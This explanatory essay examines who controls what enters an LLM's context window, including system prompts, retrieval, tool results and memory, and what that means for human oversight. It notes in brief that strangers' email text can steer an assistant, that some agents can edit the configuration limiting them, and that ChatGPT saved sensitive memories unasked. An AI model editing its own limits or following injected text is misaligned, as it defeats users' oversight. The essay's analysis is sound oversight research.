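# Who controls the context window and what that means for human oversight

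## What is in a context window, and who puts it there?

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, takes in text and produces more text in reply. The *context window* is all the text that a model can take into account when it produces a response. The user's question is one part of that text. The company behind the service adds instructions, software adds earlier messages and documents it has looked up, and some services add notes from conversations the user had months ago.

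Four kinds of people and organisations shape this text. The *provider* makes the model. The *deployer* offers it in a service, such as a bank that uses a model in its help desk. For ChatGPT and Claude, the provider is also the deployer. The *user* is the person typing. A *third party* is anyone else whose text the system reads, such as the sender of an email. *Context selection* is deciding what enters the context window, what stays and what is removed. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) attributes the quality of every response primarily to what the model "is allowed to see".

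### Tokens, calls and a model that keeps nothing

Software cuts text into *tokens* before a model processes it. A token can be a word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or a single character. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rule of thumb for English of about 75 words per 100 tokens. Every model has a limit on the tokens it can handle at once, and both the input and the response count towards it. Early models could handle 2,000 to 4,000 tokens, according to Amazon Web Services' *Context Windows*. Anthropic's *Context windows* gives a limit of a million tokens, or roughly 750,000 words, for the newest models it covers.

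A model has general knowledge from training, but it keeps nothing from one response to the next. OpenAI's guide for developers, *Conversation state*, calls each request "independent and stateless". A chatbot appears to remember earlier messages because software sends them again with the new one at the end. Some services store the history so that a developer's program need not resend it, but the model still receives the old text as input and OpenAI still charges for it. *The Missing Memory Hierarchy* (Mason, 2026) describes how the software in programming assistants also reassembles the context from scratch on every *call* (one request to the model and its response).

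An *agent* is an application that calls a model repeatedly and carries out the actions the model requests. A single user message can trigger dozens of these calls. *Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop that most popular agents share. The software starts with its standing instructions and a description of the available tools, then adds the user's message. If the combined text is too long, the software shortens it. It then sends the text to the model and adds the model's response to it. If the response requests a tool (to search a mailbox or read a file, for example), the software runs the tool, adds the result to the text, and calls the model again. The loop ends when a response contains no tool request, and the user gets that response as the answer.

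On each pass, some person, program or rule determines what the model gets. A service that never selected anything would be slower, more expensive and probably worse. Anthropic warns developers that accuracy and recall degrade as the token count grows, an effect known as "context rot". Mason calculates that a 5,000-token file kept in the context for 20 turns adds 100,000 tokens of processing, while reading it again once, when the model needs it, adds 5,000.

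### The components

| Component | Who writes it | Who selects it | Does the user normally see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Provider or deployer | Provider or deployer | No, unless the company publishes it |
| Tool definitions | Deployer, user or outside developers | Deployer's software; the user, by connecting apps | Rarely |
| User's message | User | User | Yes |
| Conversation history | User and model | Software | Yes, though the model may get a shortened version |
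| Retrieved documents | Third parties, deployer or user | Search software, or the model | Sometimes, as a list of sources |
| Tool results | Third parties and other programs | The model, by requesting the tool | In part |
| Memory | User or model | Software and model | In part, through settings |
| Summaries of earlier text | Usually a model | The same model, or fixed rules | Rarely |

The *system prompt* is the set of instructions that a provider or deployer puts before the user's messages, and it takes precedence over them. For *Who Controls the Conversation?*, Neumann, Pi and Singh (2026) collected 1,309 system prompts from company releases and public repositories. The nine that Anthropic had published averaged 11,714 characters. Most providers keep their system prompts confidential and instruct the model to do the same. Anthropic provides a simulation of how the context fills up in Claude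 Code, its programming assistant, called *コンテキストウィンドウを探索する* ("Explore the context window"). It says of the system prompt, "You never see it," and puts its length at 4,200 tokens.

Deployers can also be unaware of some of the context window's contents, at least small parts of it. For two of its older models, Anthropic inserts running counts of the remaining tokens into every request. The deployer doesn't send these counts, so a log of what it sent would not include them.

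*Retrieval* means searching a collection or the web and placing the results in the context window. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes it as appending documents, such as a company's HR policies, to what the user typed, and notes that developers have also been trying to append people's online behaviour and the timing of their meetings. The appended text is usually much longer than the user's. *Knowledge Compounding* (2026) measured a retrieval query of 3,288 input tokens, of which 2,519 were retrieved text, 709 were the system prompt, and 60 (less than 2%) were the user's question and the markers that separate messages. The retrieved text was the five passages the search software ranked highest, so a sixth passage, however relevant, had no effect on the answer. In newer agents, the model makes more of these choices. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes a "just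 in time" approach, in which the model holds only file paths or links and uses tools to load the content it selects.

*Memory* is information that the service keeps from earlier sessions and places in the context of later ones. In ChatGPT, it can draw on past chats, saved notes, the user's custom instructions, files, and connected apps such as Gmail, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*. The system decides which of this information is relevant to each response. Users can open a summary of what it remembers, but OpenAI cautions that the summary may leave out details.

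The conversation history a user can scroll through may differ from the text the model is working from. In the experiment in *Same Model, Different Harness* (2026), software stored the full conversation and built the model's "working view" from it, shortening older tool results by fixed rules as space ran out. *MoE-Context* (2026) instead uses a quick preliminary pass to judge whether each block of text is needed for the next step. Unneeded blocks are reduced to a one-line note such as "read login.py, 300 lines", and the model can retrieve the full text if necessary. Claude's consumer app summarises earlier messages when a conversation nears the limit (the general term is *compaction*) and preserves the full chat. The user may notice only what Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* describes as Claude "organizing its thoughts".

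### Forty words to an email assistant

Suppose a user opens a new conversation with an assistant that has access to their mailbox, and types: "Look through my inbox and tell me whether anyone has objected to moving the budget meeting to Thursday. If nobody has, draft a note to the team confirming the new time, but don't send it until I have read it." This message is 40 words, or about 53 tokens.

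The software first calls the model with the message, the system prompt, the tool definitions and some memory, about 17,400 tokens in all. The model responds with a request to list recent emails. The software fetches a page of them and calls the model again, now with about 30,000 tokens.

| In the second call | Tokens | Share | Could the user inspect it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's message | 53 | 0.2% | Yes |
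| System prompt | 2,900 | 9.7% | No |
| Definitions of 46 tools | 13,800 | 46.0% | No |
| Memory | 680 | 2.3% | Mostly, in settings |
| 25 emails with full text | 12,500 | 41.7% | Yes, in the mailbox |
| Model's tool request, message markers | 67 | 0.2% | No |
| Total | 30,000 | | About 44% |

The example is invented, but most of the sizes come from real systems. The system prompt is as long as the average Anthropic prompt that Neumann and colleagues collected. The number of tools, 46, comes from the test assistant that Singh, Uniyal and colleagues built at Microsoft in *EmailBench* (2026). Anthropic's *Tool search* puts the definitions of 50 tools at 10,000 to 20,000 tokens, so 300 tokens per tool is the middle of that range. The memory file is the size of the one in the Claude Code simulation. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) used an inbox tool that returns up to 25 emails at a time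 with their full text. The figure of 500 tokens per email is a guess.

The user wrote about one token in 570. Loading tool definitions only when needed, as Anthropic's tool search does by default, would shrink the total considerably, but even without any definitions the user would have written about a third of one percent of the tokens.

The 44% figure needs a qualification. The user could open any of those 25 emails, but cannot tell which 25 the model received unless the interface lists them. Without help from the interface, the user can be certain only of the 53 tokens they typed.

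Logs from real sessions show a similar breakdown. The blogger johndamask, in *TIL*, published a Claude Code readout showing 31,400 tokens in use, of which 14,300 were built-in tools, 2,900 were system prompt, and 7,200 were messages of any kind. Mason analyzed 857 Claude Code sessions by one heavy user and found that tool results made up 79.4% of the conversation, the assistant's text 12.7% and the user's text 7.9%. Those sessions reflect one person doing one kind of work, but *In-Model Context Compression with Agentic Soft Tokens for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) also found that tool results made up the largest share of user sessions with several recent models. Tool output also tends to stay in the context. In Mason's median session between a person and the assistant, the model processed each byte of tool output about 84 times.

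### Adding, removing, seeing, ordering

"Control over the context" covers four powers that different people can hold: *adding* text, *removing* text (which includes keeping it out in the first place), *seeing* what the model received, and *ordering* the text.

The order of material in a context window can affect how well a model uses it. AWS reports that models do best with information at the beginning or end of a long input and worse with material in the middle, though this is an older finding that may hold less strongly for current models. Order also determines what the model receives when software cuts a list short. For example, the inbox tool in *Lost in Context Compaction* returns the newest emails first, so if the only objection to Thursday is in the 26th email, the model will not receive it unless it fetches another page.

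A stranger who emails the user can add text to the context but cannot see, change, remove or reorder the rest of it. Anyone can read the system prompts that xAI publishes for its chatbot Grok, but readers cannot change them. A ChatGPT user who turns Memory off removes a whole class of material, apart from some limited safety uses, but may never have known which parts of it the system was using. An engineer who writes the ranking rule for a search tool determines the order of documents that other people wrote and that the engineer will never read. Mason built a program that sits between an assistant and the provider and replaces old tool results with short notes. The assistant software that sent the text receives no indication that anything was removed.

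Users can also have less control over removing information than a button's label suggests. Deleting a chat in ChatGPT does not necessarily delete a saved memory that came from it, and the option "Don't mention this again" leaves the original source in place.

### What a person needs in order to oversee

*Human oversight* here means a person's ability to understand what a system is doing, judge it, and intervene in time. Statutes attach duties to the term, but this definition covers only the ability. Understanding, judging, and intervening all depend on knowing what the model was given.

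Hidden instructions can make a model's behaviour harder to understand. In July 2025 Grok began adopting racist personas, which xAI attributed to "unauthorized changes" to the system prompt. Someone who saw only Grok's answers could not have known whether the instructions or the model had changed. Neumann and colleagues point out that users may routinely attribute behaviour to the model when it comes from instructions they cannot see.

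The answer is hard to judge because the model received only the 25 emails. "Nobody has objected" may be true of those emails and false of the whole mailbox. Knowing that the software ran without errors doesn't help much either. In tests by Singh and colleagues, the best of eight models completed 99.7% of its tool calls without a failure but passed only 33.5% of the tasks, partly, they say, because a call can succeed and still fetch the wrong items. Those models dated from 2025 and early 2026, and newer ones may well pass more, but a user would still need to know what the assistant fetched to catch the mistakes.

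To be able to intervene in time, the user in the example asked to read the note before it goes out. In many systems, a request like that is only text in the context. The test inbox in *Lost in Context Compaction* had no separate approval step for deleting emails, so the user's instruction to wait was the only safeguard. If the software drops such an instruction when it shortens the history, the user would need to step in before the next action but has no reason to think so.

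The user in the example needs to know only which emails the assistant looked at and whether "don't send it" is still in the context window. Users shouldn't have to read everything the model reads. Thirty thousand tokens is about 22,500 words, which nobody will read to settle the date of a meeting, and reading them would not reveal which parts changed the answer.

How people and companies divide the four powers affects user understanding, manipulation and accountability. It affects whether the person who reads "nobody has objected" knows how little evidence supports it. It also matters for manipulation, because a deployer, or a stranger with the user's email address, can try to steer the answer with text the user never sees. If the note goes out early, somebody has to answer for a result to which many contributed: the user wrote 53 tokens, the deployer wrote the instructions, strangers and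 colleagues wrote the emails, and a program chose among them.

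## When should a system choose for the user, ask, or leave the choice alone?

The email assistant fetched 25 messages without asking which ones the user cared about, and most users would have found the question annoying. But they might want to be asked before the software adds a note about their health, saved last spring, to a request about something else. In the 1990s, interface researchers developed a rule for when a program should act, ask or do nothing, usually for choices such as whether to open a window or offer help. The rule works well for deciding whether to include a single private fact, but poorly for deciding what goes into a whole context window.

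### The dispute over interface agents

In *direct manipulation*, the user acts on visible objects, such as by dragging a file into a folder, and sees the effect at once. An *interface agent* watches what the user is doing and takes actions for them. *A Scoping Review of Mixed Initiative Visual Analytics in the Automation Renaissance* (Monadjemi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) recounts a 1990s debate in which the computer scientist Pattie Maes argued for agents and Ben Shneiderman argued for direct manipulation. Supporters of direct manipulation wanted interfaces that people could understand, predict and control. Supporters of agents replied that computers could already do far more than an untrained person could get them to do by hand. Microsoft's Clippy, an animated assistant introduced in 1996, did not help the case for agents because it offered help when nobody needed it.

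Both sides made a valid point that also applies to context windows. Nobody can pick 30,000 tokens by hand, but a user who did not pick them has trouble predicting the model's answer.

Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) argued for combining the two approaches. He thought agents failed because they guessed badly at what users wanted, ignored the consequences of being wrong, acted at bad moments and gave people too few chances to steer them or repair the results. He proposed a *mixed-initiative interface* instead, in which both the person and the system can start actions, and control passes between them.

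*Mixed-Initiative Interaction = Mixed Computation* (Ramakrishnan, Capra and Pérez-Quiñones, 2002) gives a simple example of a caller ordering pizza by telephone. The system asks what size the caller would like, and the caller answers that they want a sausage pizza. A rigid system would stall, but a mixed-initiative one records the topping, asks about the size again and later skips its question about toppings.

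*Mixed-Initiative Interaction* (Allen, Horvitz and colleagues, 1999) describes a strategy in which each party contributes what it does best at the most suitable time. *Conversational Information Seeking* (Zamani, Trippas and colleagues, 2023) sets out Allen's four levels of mixed initiative. At the lowest level, one party volunteers important information. At the second, it asks a question and leads the conversation until the matter is clear. At the third, it takes over a predefined part of the task and then hands control back. At the highest, the parties negotiate who should lead. When Allen's group studied people planning together, clarification made up 27% of the interactions, more than any other type of mixed initiative, which suggests that people accept many questions from a competent partner.

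Researchers still disagree about what qualifies as mixed initiative. Jiang and Arkin (2015), in *Mixed-Initiative Human-Robot Interaction*, propose a strict test in which each member of the team must have the authority to step in and take control from the other. They complain that many robot systems fail this test because only the human can take control. Context selection tends to fail for the opposite reason, since a user can add a message or switch off memory but cannot take over the system prompt or the rule that ranks search results.

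### How LookOut decided

Horvitz tested his principles on LookOut, an assistant for Microsoft's email and calendar program, Outlook. When the user opened a message, a text classifier estimated the probability that they would want to see their calendar or make an appointment. The version Horvitz described initially learned from about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling. Depending on the probability, LookOut did nothing, asked the user, or went ahead. When it went ahead, it searched the message for a date and time, opened the calendar and filled in a draft appointment, which the user could correct before saving.

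Much of the design was meant to reduce the trouble caused by wrong guesses. If LookOut could not work out the day, it opened a view of the whole week. Horvitz called this a preference for "doing less" but doing it correctly. If the user ignored a question, the animated character that had asked it made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. LookOut also waited before offering help, and waited longer after long messages, because users wanted time to read. Users could click an icon to get help that LookOut had not offered.

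Software that selects context can also do less by giving a model only the information a task requires. For a restaurant recommendation, it could tell the model that the user avoids gluten and leave out the diagnosis behind it.

Two more of the twelve principles concern what a system retains. Horvitz wanted systems to keep learning from what the user did and to remember recent interactions so that the user could refer back to them naturally. A service such as ChatGPT goes much further than that memory, because it selects which old information is relevant instead of relying on the user to refer to it.

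### The expected-utility rule

LookOut's choice between acting, asking and waiting rests on a calculation of *expected utility*, the average value of an option once each possible outcome is weighted by its probability. Let *p* be the probability that the user wants the action, and let *u* stand for how good an outcome is for the user. Acting is then worth

*p* × u(act, wanted) + (1 − *p*) × u(act, unwanted)

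and doing nothing is worth

*p* × u(wait, wanted) + (1 − *p*) × u(wait, unwanted).

The system should act when the first sum is larger. Two differences make the comparison easier to read. The benefit of acting when the user wants it is *B* = u(act, wanted) − u(wait, wanted). The harm of acting when the user does not want it is *H* = u(wait, unwanted) − u(act, unwanted). Subtracting one sum from the other shows that acting wins when *p* × *B* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *H*, which is the same as

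*p* > *H* / (*H* + *B*).

If the harm of an unwanted action equals the benefit of a wanted one, the system should act whenever the user is more likely than not to want the action. If the harm is nine times the benefit, the system should act only when the user is at least 90% likely to want it.

Suppose that opening the calendar is worth 1 if the user wants it and 0.5 if they do not, while leaving it closed is worth 0.6 if they want it (they have to click the icon) and 1 if they do not. Then *B* is 0.4, *H* is 0.5, and LookOut should open the calendar when the probability that the user wants it is above about 0.56. Horvitz points out that these values shift with circumstances. An unwanted window is worse for someone concentrating on other work, and if its value falls from 0.5 to 0.2, the threshold rises to 0.67. Missing help is worse for a user in a hurry. If leaving a wanted calendar closed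 is worth 0.2 instead of 0.6, and the other values are as they were at first, the threshold drops to about 0.38.

Asking is a third option, worth *p* × u(ask, wanted) + (1 − *p*) × u(ask, unwanted). A question usually does less harm than an unwanted action and less good than a wanted action taken without asking. When both are true and questions are not too burdensome, there are two thresholds for *p*. The system should do nothing below the lower threshold, ask between the two, and act above the upper one. The formula above gives the lower threshold when applied to asking versus doing nothing, and the upper threshold when applied to acting versus asking.

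### One remembered fact

Suppose a user once told an assistant that they have epilepsy, and the service saved this. They now ask for help writing to a new manager about working hours. They may want the letter to mention epilepsy because it explains why they can't work nights, but they may equally want to keep it from the manager. The software has to decide whether to add the fact to the prompt. The values below are invented.

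| Option | If the user wants the fact used | If not | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add it | 1 | −1 | 2*p* − 1 |
| Leave it out | 0 | 1 | 1 − *p* |
| Ask | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Asking is worth 0.8 either way because it leads to the right result, worth 1, minus 0.2 for the interruption. (Horvitz's scale runs from zero to one, but stretching or shifting the scale does not move the thresholds.)

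The software should leave the fact out when *p* is below 0.2, because 1 − *p* is then more than the 0.8 that asking is worth. It should add the fact when *p* is above 0.9, because 2*p* − 1 is then more than 0.8. Between those thresholds, it should ask. If it could not ask, it would have to switch from leaving the fact out to adding it at *p* = 2/3, where either choice is worth only a third of a point.

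With these values, the software should ask over most of the range of probabilities, which seems right for a fact of this kind. Even the upper threshold is not especially cautious, since one in ten facts added at a probability of exactly 0.9 is one the user wanted kept out.

When a system asks before using a personal fact, a program separate from the model has to ask the question and hold the fact back until the user responds. If the model itself writes "Should I mention your epilepsy?", the epilepsy is already in its context window and can affect the answer whatever the user replies. The question can also reveal the fact to someone else looking at the screen. Zamani and colleagues add that people need to know why a system wants personal information, what it will do with it and what happens if they refuse, and that spoken interfaces rarely have a way to show this.

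### Hundreds of facts and no visible errors

LookOut came with default utilities, and users could change them or set the two thresholds themselves. This was manageable because an unwanted calendar is about the same nuisance every time, whereas the harm of revealing a fact depends on the fact and on who reads the result. If the value of mentioning epilepsy to this manager when the user didn't want it mentioned were −9 instead of −1, the upper threshold would rise from 0.9 to 0.98. Software that assumed −1 and estimated *p* at 0.95 would add the fact without asking. The true expected value of adding it would be 0.5, compared with 0.8 for asking.

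A more capable model would probably estimate *p* better, but it can't determine how much a disclosure would hurt someone who has never mentioned it. Horvitz's rule also uses the user's utilities, and a company has a reason to use different ones if it loses customers when its product asks too many questions but loses nothing when a letter embarrasses one of them.

The rule also depends on people noticing mistakes, and LookOut's were hard to miss. An unwanted calendar appeared on the screen, and a user who wanted the calendar when LookOut hadn't opened it could open it themselves. If they did so soon after reading a message, LookOut saved the message as an example of one that called for scheduling, which improved its later estimates.

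An omission from a context window leaves no such trace. Someone who reads "nobody has objected" has no reason to look for the 26th email, so they don't correct anything. Software that learns from behaviour would treat this as satisfaction and might increase its confidence in the selection that failed. Unwanted additions are a little easier to catch, but only when the answer mentions them. A remembered fact that only changes the tone of a letter, or the options a model recommends, can go unnoticed for months.

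*Reflections on Challenges and Promises of Mixed-Initiative Interaction* (Horvitz, 2007) describes the core challenge as mutual understanding, which requires people and systems working together to reach shared beliefs about the situation, their goals and what each will contribute. The email user and the assistant don't share these beliefs, because the user wrongly thinks the assistant has looked through the whole inbox.

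LookOut decided about one message at a time, but a single call to a model can involve 46 tool definitions, 25 emails and a file of memories, which the software may have chosen over hundreds of other items. Answering 200 questions about what to include, at five seconds each, would take the user more than 16 minutes.

The formula alone does not rule this out. If each question is worth 0.8 and the alternatives are worth less, then by the formula the software should ask all 200. The mistake is to assume that every question burdens the user equally. A person answering the fortieth question in a row is irritated and may have stopped reading, so the question is a greater burden and the answer is less reliable. In the epilepsy example, if the value of asking falls from 0.8 to 0.5, the range in which the software should ask shrinks to between 0.5 and 0.75. If the value falls below a third, the software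 should never ask.

The value of an item can also depend on the other items. The one email that objects to Thursday matters because the other 25 do not object. Two facts that are harmless separately, such as a job title and a small town, may identify a person together. Judging each item separately misses these effects, but checking every combination is impractical because there are more than 33 million ways to select from 25 emails.

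### Asking once about a whole category

To avoid asking about every item, a system can ask about categories ("May I use health information when you write to people at work?") or let the user set standing rules. LookOut did a version of this by letting users set their two thresholds in advance. *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* (Amershi, Weld, Horvitz and colleagues, 2019) made it general advice. The paper proposed 18 guidelines, distilled from more than 150 recommendations, according to Microsoft's *Guidelines for human-AI interaction design*. One is to give users global controls over what a system monitors and how it behaves.

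How well this works depends on the categories. Suppose health information could be useful on 100 occasions, and the user would welcome it on 50 of them. With the values from the epilepsy example, asking every time is worth 80 points. A rule that always allows health information is worth nothing, because the 50 good results and the 50 bad ones cancel out, and a rule that always forbids it is worth 50. By this arithmetic, a single switch for all health information is worse than asking every time.

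Suppose we divide the same 100 occasions by purpose. Fifty are medical questions, and the user wants the information used in 48 of them. The other 50 are messages to other people, and the user wants it used in two. Allowing the information for medical questions is worth 46 points, and forbidding it in messages is worth 48. Subtracting 0.4 for the two questions the system asks leaves 93.6 points, more than it would get by asking all 100 times. The useful categories here combine a kind of information with a purpose, so a settings page that lists only kinds of information would not let the user make this distinction.

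Real categories will seldom divide so neatly, and people may not know their own rules beforehand. Chopra, Shankar and colleagues (2026) encountered this in *Who's Keeping Score?*, a study of language models that score texts such as job applications. They first watched 12 practitioners try to correct the scores through ordinary chat. One wanted a local change but the model rescored everything, while another expected a broad change that affected very few candidates. Participants worked out their criteria as they looked at results, and one wondered whether the list of criteria would ever be complete.

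The researchers then built Attune, which drafts criteria and rules from the data and lets users edit them directly. It was more accurate and easier to steer than ordinary prompting on three sets of tasks, and the eight domain experts who tried it quickly came to trust its criteria. These results are encouraging for standing rules, though eight people is a small group and quick trust can be misplaced. Attune's users could also see every score, so they could find a patient rated 4 who should have been a 3 and revise the rule. Most context selection doesn't show users what a memory rule let in or kept out, so they can't revise the rule based on its results.

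Kunkel and Doosthosseini (2026), in *The Power of Meta Access in the Software of the Future*, apply the same thinking to chat assistants. They propose levels of access that start with help on the program's own features, then add chat titles and settings, then summaries and messages, then changes that the user confirms, and finally full control of the program. A user could permit one level without permitting the next. Their prototype supports changes that users confirm and can reverse, but they leave for future evaluation whether this kind of access helps people.

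They also warn that some agents can edit the configuration that limits them. Such an agent could change a standing rule as easily as any other setting. A rule that exists only as a sentence in the context is also weak, because the software may drop it and the model may not follow it. Kunkel and Doosthosseini describe a stronger safeguard from earlier security research, in which separate software checks every tool request against rules that the user has confirmed.

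Even a perfectly enforced rule determines only what the system *may* use. The email user has already allowed the assistant to read the whole inbox, so asking for permission again would not help when the software selects 25 permitted emails and leaves out the one that matters. Allen's lowest level of initiative, volunteering information, suits this case better. The assistant could add that it read the 25 newest emails and that 140 older ones remain. The user can read that in a few seconds and, if content with the answer, doesn't have to decide anything. A careful user can ask for the rest before the note goes to the team, although neither the user nor the assistant can tell from the count whether any of those 140 contains an objection.

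## How much of the context do users choose and see today?

Most of what enters a context window leaves no record that outsiders can study. ChatGPT's memory was an exception for a while, because the chat histories that users can download from OpenAI used to show each time the system saved something about them. Two research teams collected donated histories and counted how many of these saves the user had asked for.

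### Who decided what ChatGPT remembered

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied 80 regular ChatGPT users, mostly in Europe and the United States. ChatGPT saved memories by calling a tool named "bio", and the chat history recorded each call. The researchers found 2,050 memories from 65 of the 80 users. For each memory, they searched the user's preceding message for phrases such as "remember", "note that", "save" and "forget". Only 84 messages (4%) contained such a request, so the researchers attributed the other 96% of the memories to the system.

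A search for trigger words can flag messages that aren't requests to save something and miss messages that are. "Do you remember the news?" contains a trigger word but doesn't ask ChatGPT to save anything, while "from now on, use British spelling" is arguably a request but contains no trigger word. The phrases that Dash and colleagues list are also all in English, although 30 of the 65 users wrote mainly in other languages. If the full list was also only in English, the search would have missed a request in Italian to remember an allergy.

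Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, dealt with the language problem by searching for requests in English, Portuguese, Hindi and Urdu. They accepted near matches to allow for typing errors. The histories they searched came from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan and ran up to February 2026. They classed 95.36% of 7,051 memory updates, from 766 users, as automatic.

The two figures are so close that missed languages probably don't explain the first one. Both teams could still have overlooked requests in unusual wording, but even if the second search found only one request in four, users would have asked for less than a fifth of the memories.

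It is less clear whether this contradicts what OpenAI told its users. Zaman and Hoque think it does, because OpenAI promised on its help page, "You're in control of what ChatGPT remembers." But OpenAI also said on that page that ChatGPT might save useful details without being asked, and Dash and colleagues accept that the practice fitted the policy. Users who left memory on had agreed to automatic saving, but they had much less say over which facts were saved. They also didn't always find out what had been saved, because the "memory updated" notice did not appear every time when Zaman and Hoque tried ChatGPT themselves.

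### What ended up in memory

Dash and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o to classify the memories. It labeled 28% of them as containing personal data, as European data-protection law defines it. It put 7% of all the memories, about 143, in the law's special categories, which include health and religion, although OpenAI said it had trained ChatGPT not to save sensitive information unless the user asked. Users requested only 84 memories of any kind, so even if all of those were sensitive, ChatGPT saved about 60 sensitive memories without being asked. That count is approximate because GPT-4o's labels matched human annotators' labels only 74% of the time on average.

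The model also found psychological information in 52% of the memories. One memory recorded that a user felt lonely despite having friends and family. But the most common category by far was "desires", which includes ordinary preferences and goals, so a taste in music could count.

Most memories reflected what users had said, though the paper's headline figure of 84% is weaker evidence of this than it sounds. It is the average share of a memory's words that also appear in the user's messages or in earlier memories. A long history contains most common words anyway, and counting earlier memories means a mistaken memory can make a later one look supported. The share was 63% when the researchers compared memories only with the user's messages in the same conversation.

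In a better test, they also had GPT-4o judge whether each memory followed from the history. It rated 77% as stated or paraphrased, 14% as logical inferences, and 9% as weakly supported or unsupported. That 9% is about three memories for each user who had any. Some may have come from uploaded files that the judge did not receive. Others went slightly beyond the history, as when a request for bands like Nirvana became "User likes Nirvana."

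Zaman and Hoque report health disclosures in 41% of memory entries, which is probably too high. The model they used gave 82% of the entries its lowest risk score, which their instructions reserved for text with no personal health data. By that measure, 18% of entries contain health data, and about 4% pose a high or extreme risk, for example by naming a clinic or a stigmatised condition. Zaman and Hoque also point out that memory can turn a passing complaint into a lasting description, so that someone who once asked about a cough is recorded as having a persistent cough.

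### What ChatGPT users can see and remove now

Both studies describe memory when it was a list of separate entries. In June 2026 OpenAI introduced a version with a background process, which it calls "dreaming", that draws on many chats and keeps rewriting a broader picture of the user. Users now get a *memory summary*, which they can correct by typing or by highlighting a passage. OpenAI says the summary may leave out details that are less relevant, unsuitable for a summary, or drawn from sources that ChatGPT does not display individually. Users can go back to the list where that option is available.

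Zaman and Hoque report that the downloadable history no longer seems to include memory entries. Outsiders therefore can't repeat the count for the new version. The share of memory that users deliberately choose has probably not risen, because the new process doesn't require a request.

Since May 2026, ChatGPT has also shown a Sources list under some answers. It can include a past chat, a saved memory, a custom instruction (standing guidance that the user wrote), a file or an email. Users can open a source, mark it as irrelevant, and in some cases correct or delete it. This is a real improvement in what users can see, but they see it only after the model has used the material, and OpenAI warns that Sources "may not show every factor that shaped a response." Memory can also affect an answer indirectly. ChatGPT may use a remembered diet or location to word a web search, which affects which pages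 the model receives.

Removing a fact is harder than finding it, because the same fact can exist in several places. Suppose the user who told ChatGPT about their epilepsy now wants to remove that information. The chat contains their original words, a saved memory may contain a separate copy, the summary may mention it, and a connected mailbox may hold a letter from the neurologist. Each control affects only some of these.

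| What the user does | What changes | What stays |
|---|---|---|
| Selects "Don't mention this again" | ChatGPT refers to the fact less | The chat, file or email it came from |
| Deletes a saved memory | ChatGPT stops using that memory | Mentions in past chats; possibly a log, for up to 30 days |
| Deletes a chat | That chat is no longer a source | Any separate memory saved from it |
| Turns off "Reference chat history" | OpenAI schedules what it derived from past chats for deletion within 30 days | The chats and the saved memories |
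| Selects "Delete and turn off memory" | The information in the summary goes, and Memory stops | Past chats, which ChatGPT may draw on again if Memory comes back on |
| Disconnects an app | ChatGPT loses future access to it | Past chats that used its content |

The option "Don't mention this again" is the easiest to misread. It applies to future answers, but a user could think it deletes the information. To remove a saved memory properly, OpenAI tells users to delete both the memory and the chat where they first shared the fact, then check the summary, other chats (including archived ones), files and connected apps.

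A temporary chat avoids the problem by creating no memories. The user can also choose, before it starts, whether it may use existing memories. But they have to know in advance that they will say something private, and saving the chat later turns it into an ordinary one.

### Claude and Gemini

In *What should AI forget?*, Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026) reviewed the documentation of ChatGPT's rivals in September 2026. Claude and Gemini offer the same broad choices as ChatGPT. Users can turn memory off, delete what the system kept, or start a chat that adds nothing to memory.

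In August 2026 Anthropic began to keep topics such as health, ethnicity, religion, politics and gender identity out of Claude's memory unless the user changes the setting, with tighter limits on government identifiers and account numbers. It also began showing users what Claude remembers as a set of topics they can edit. At the same time, it joined the memory of ordinary chats to that of Cowork, its product for longer tasks, so something a user mentions in a chat can now affect work done in Cowork.

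Google's Gemini can draw on a user's emails, files, calendar, photos, contacts and location, and on inferences across them. Google warns that to remove a fact that came from a connected app, users may have to both delete the relevant chats and disconnect the app, since either can supply the fact again.

Nobody outside the companies can say whether Claude or Gemini users choose more of what these systems remember than ChatGPT users do. Zaman and Hoque exported their own data from Claude and Gemini and found no memory records like ChatGPT's.

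### Instructions above the user's

Users have less control over the system prompt than over memory. They can't edit it, and its author can change it without telling them. Anthropic and xAI publish their system prompts, but few other companies do.

Dash and colleagues cited a copy of the GPT-5 system prompt, from a public collection of leaked prompts, to describe what ChatGPT was supposed to remember. The prompt included an instruction not to save sensitive facts unless the user asked. The researchers' data contained sensitive memories from various dates and models, a reminder that reading an instruction doesn't establish whether a model follows it. Users also can't check that a published prompt matches the one in their own conversation.

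When instructions conflict, OpenAI's public Model Spec puts the company's own rules first, then the developer's instructions, then the user's. Anthropic's constitution for Claude similarly puts Anthropic first, the deployer (which it calls the operator) second and the user third. So if a bank restricts its assistant to banking, a customer can't lift the restriction by asking. Under both documents, the model should treat a command inside an email or web page as information with no authority of its own.

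There are good reasons for this order. A bank could not offer the service if any customer could cancel its rules, and Anthropic limits what deployers may do. For instance, Claude should tell users what it can't help with, even if it can't say why. But the order also means that users usually can't see the instructions with the most authority. If a user's own standing instruction stops working, they may be unable to tell whether a higher instruction overrode it, the software dropped it, or the model made a mistake.

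### Control by an administrator

In many workplaces, an administrator decides for users what the context includes. GitLab, a platform on which teams store and develop software, has an AI assistant called Duo that reads a project's files. *AI Context Management* (dmishunov, 2023), a GitLab design proposal, would let project administrators determine which files the software may automatically include in what Duo receives, and let users add their own material, such as the files open in their editor.

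The proposed policy was a short text file stored with the project's code, which would give it a history of changes. By default it would block every file except those on a list. Before each request, the software would list candidate files, check them against the policy, fetch only the permitted ones and send them to the model. A panel would show users what they had added and let them edit it at any time, but it would not cover the files that the software picked automatically. The six-step plan put the administrator's policy first and the user's panel fifth.

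GitLab later reversed the default. Under the plan in GitLab's *Duo Context Exclusion*, Duo can use any file unless an administrator excludes it. This is more convenient, but if an administrator forgets to exclude a file of passwords, Duo may send it to the model. Under the first design, forgetting a file made Duo's answer less informed.

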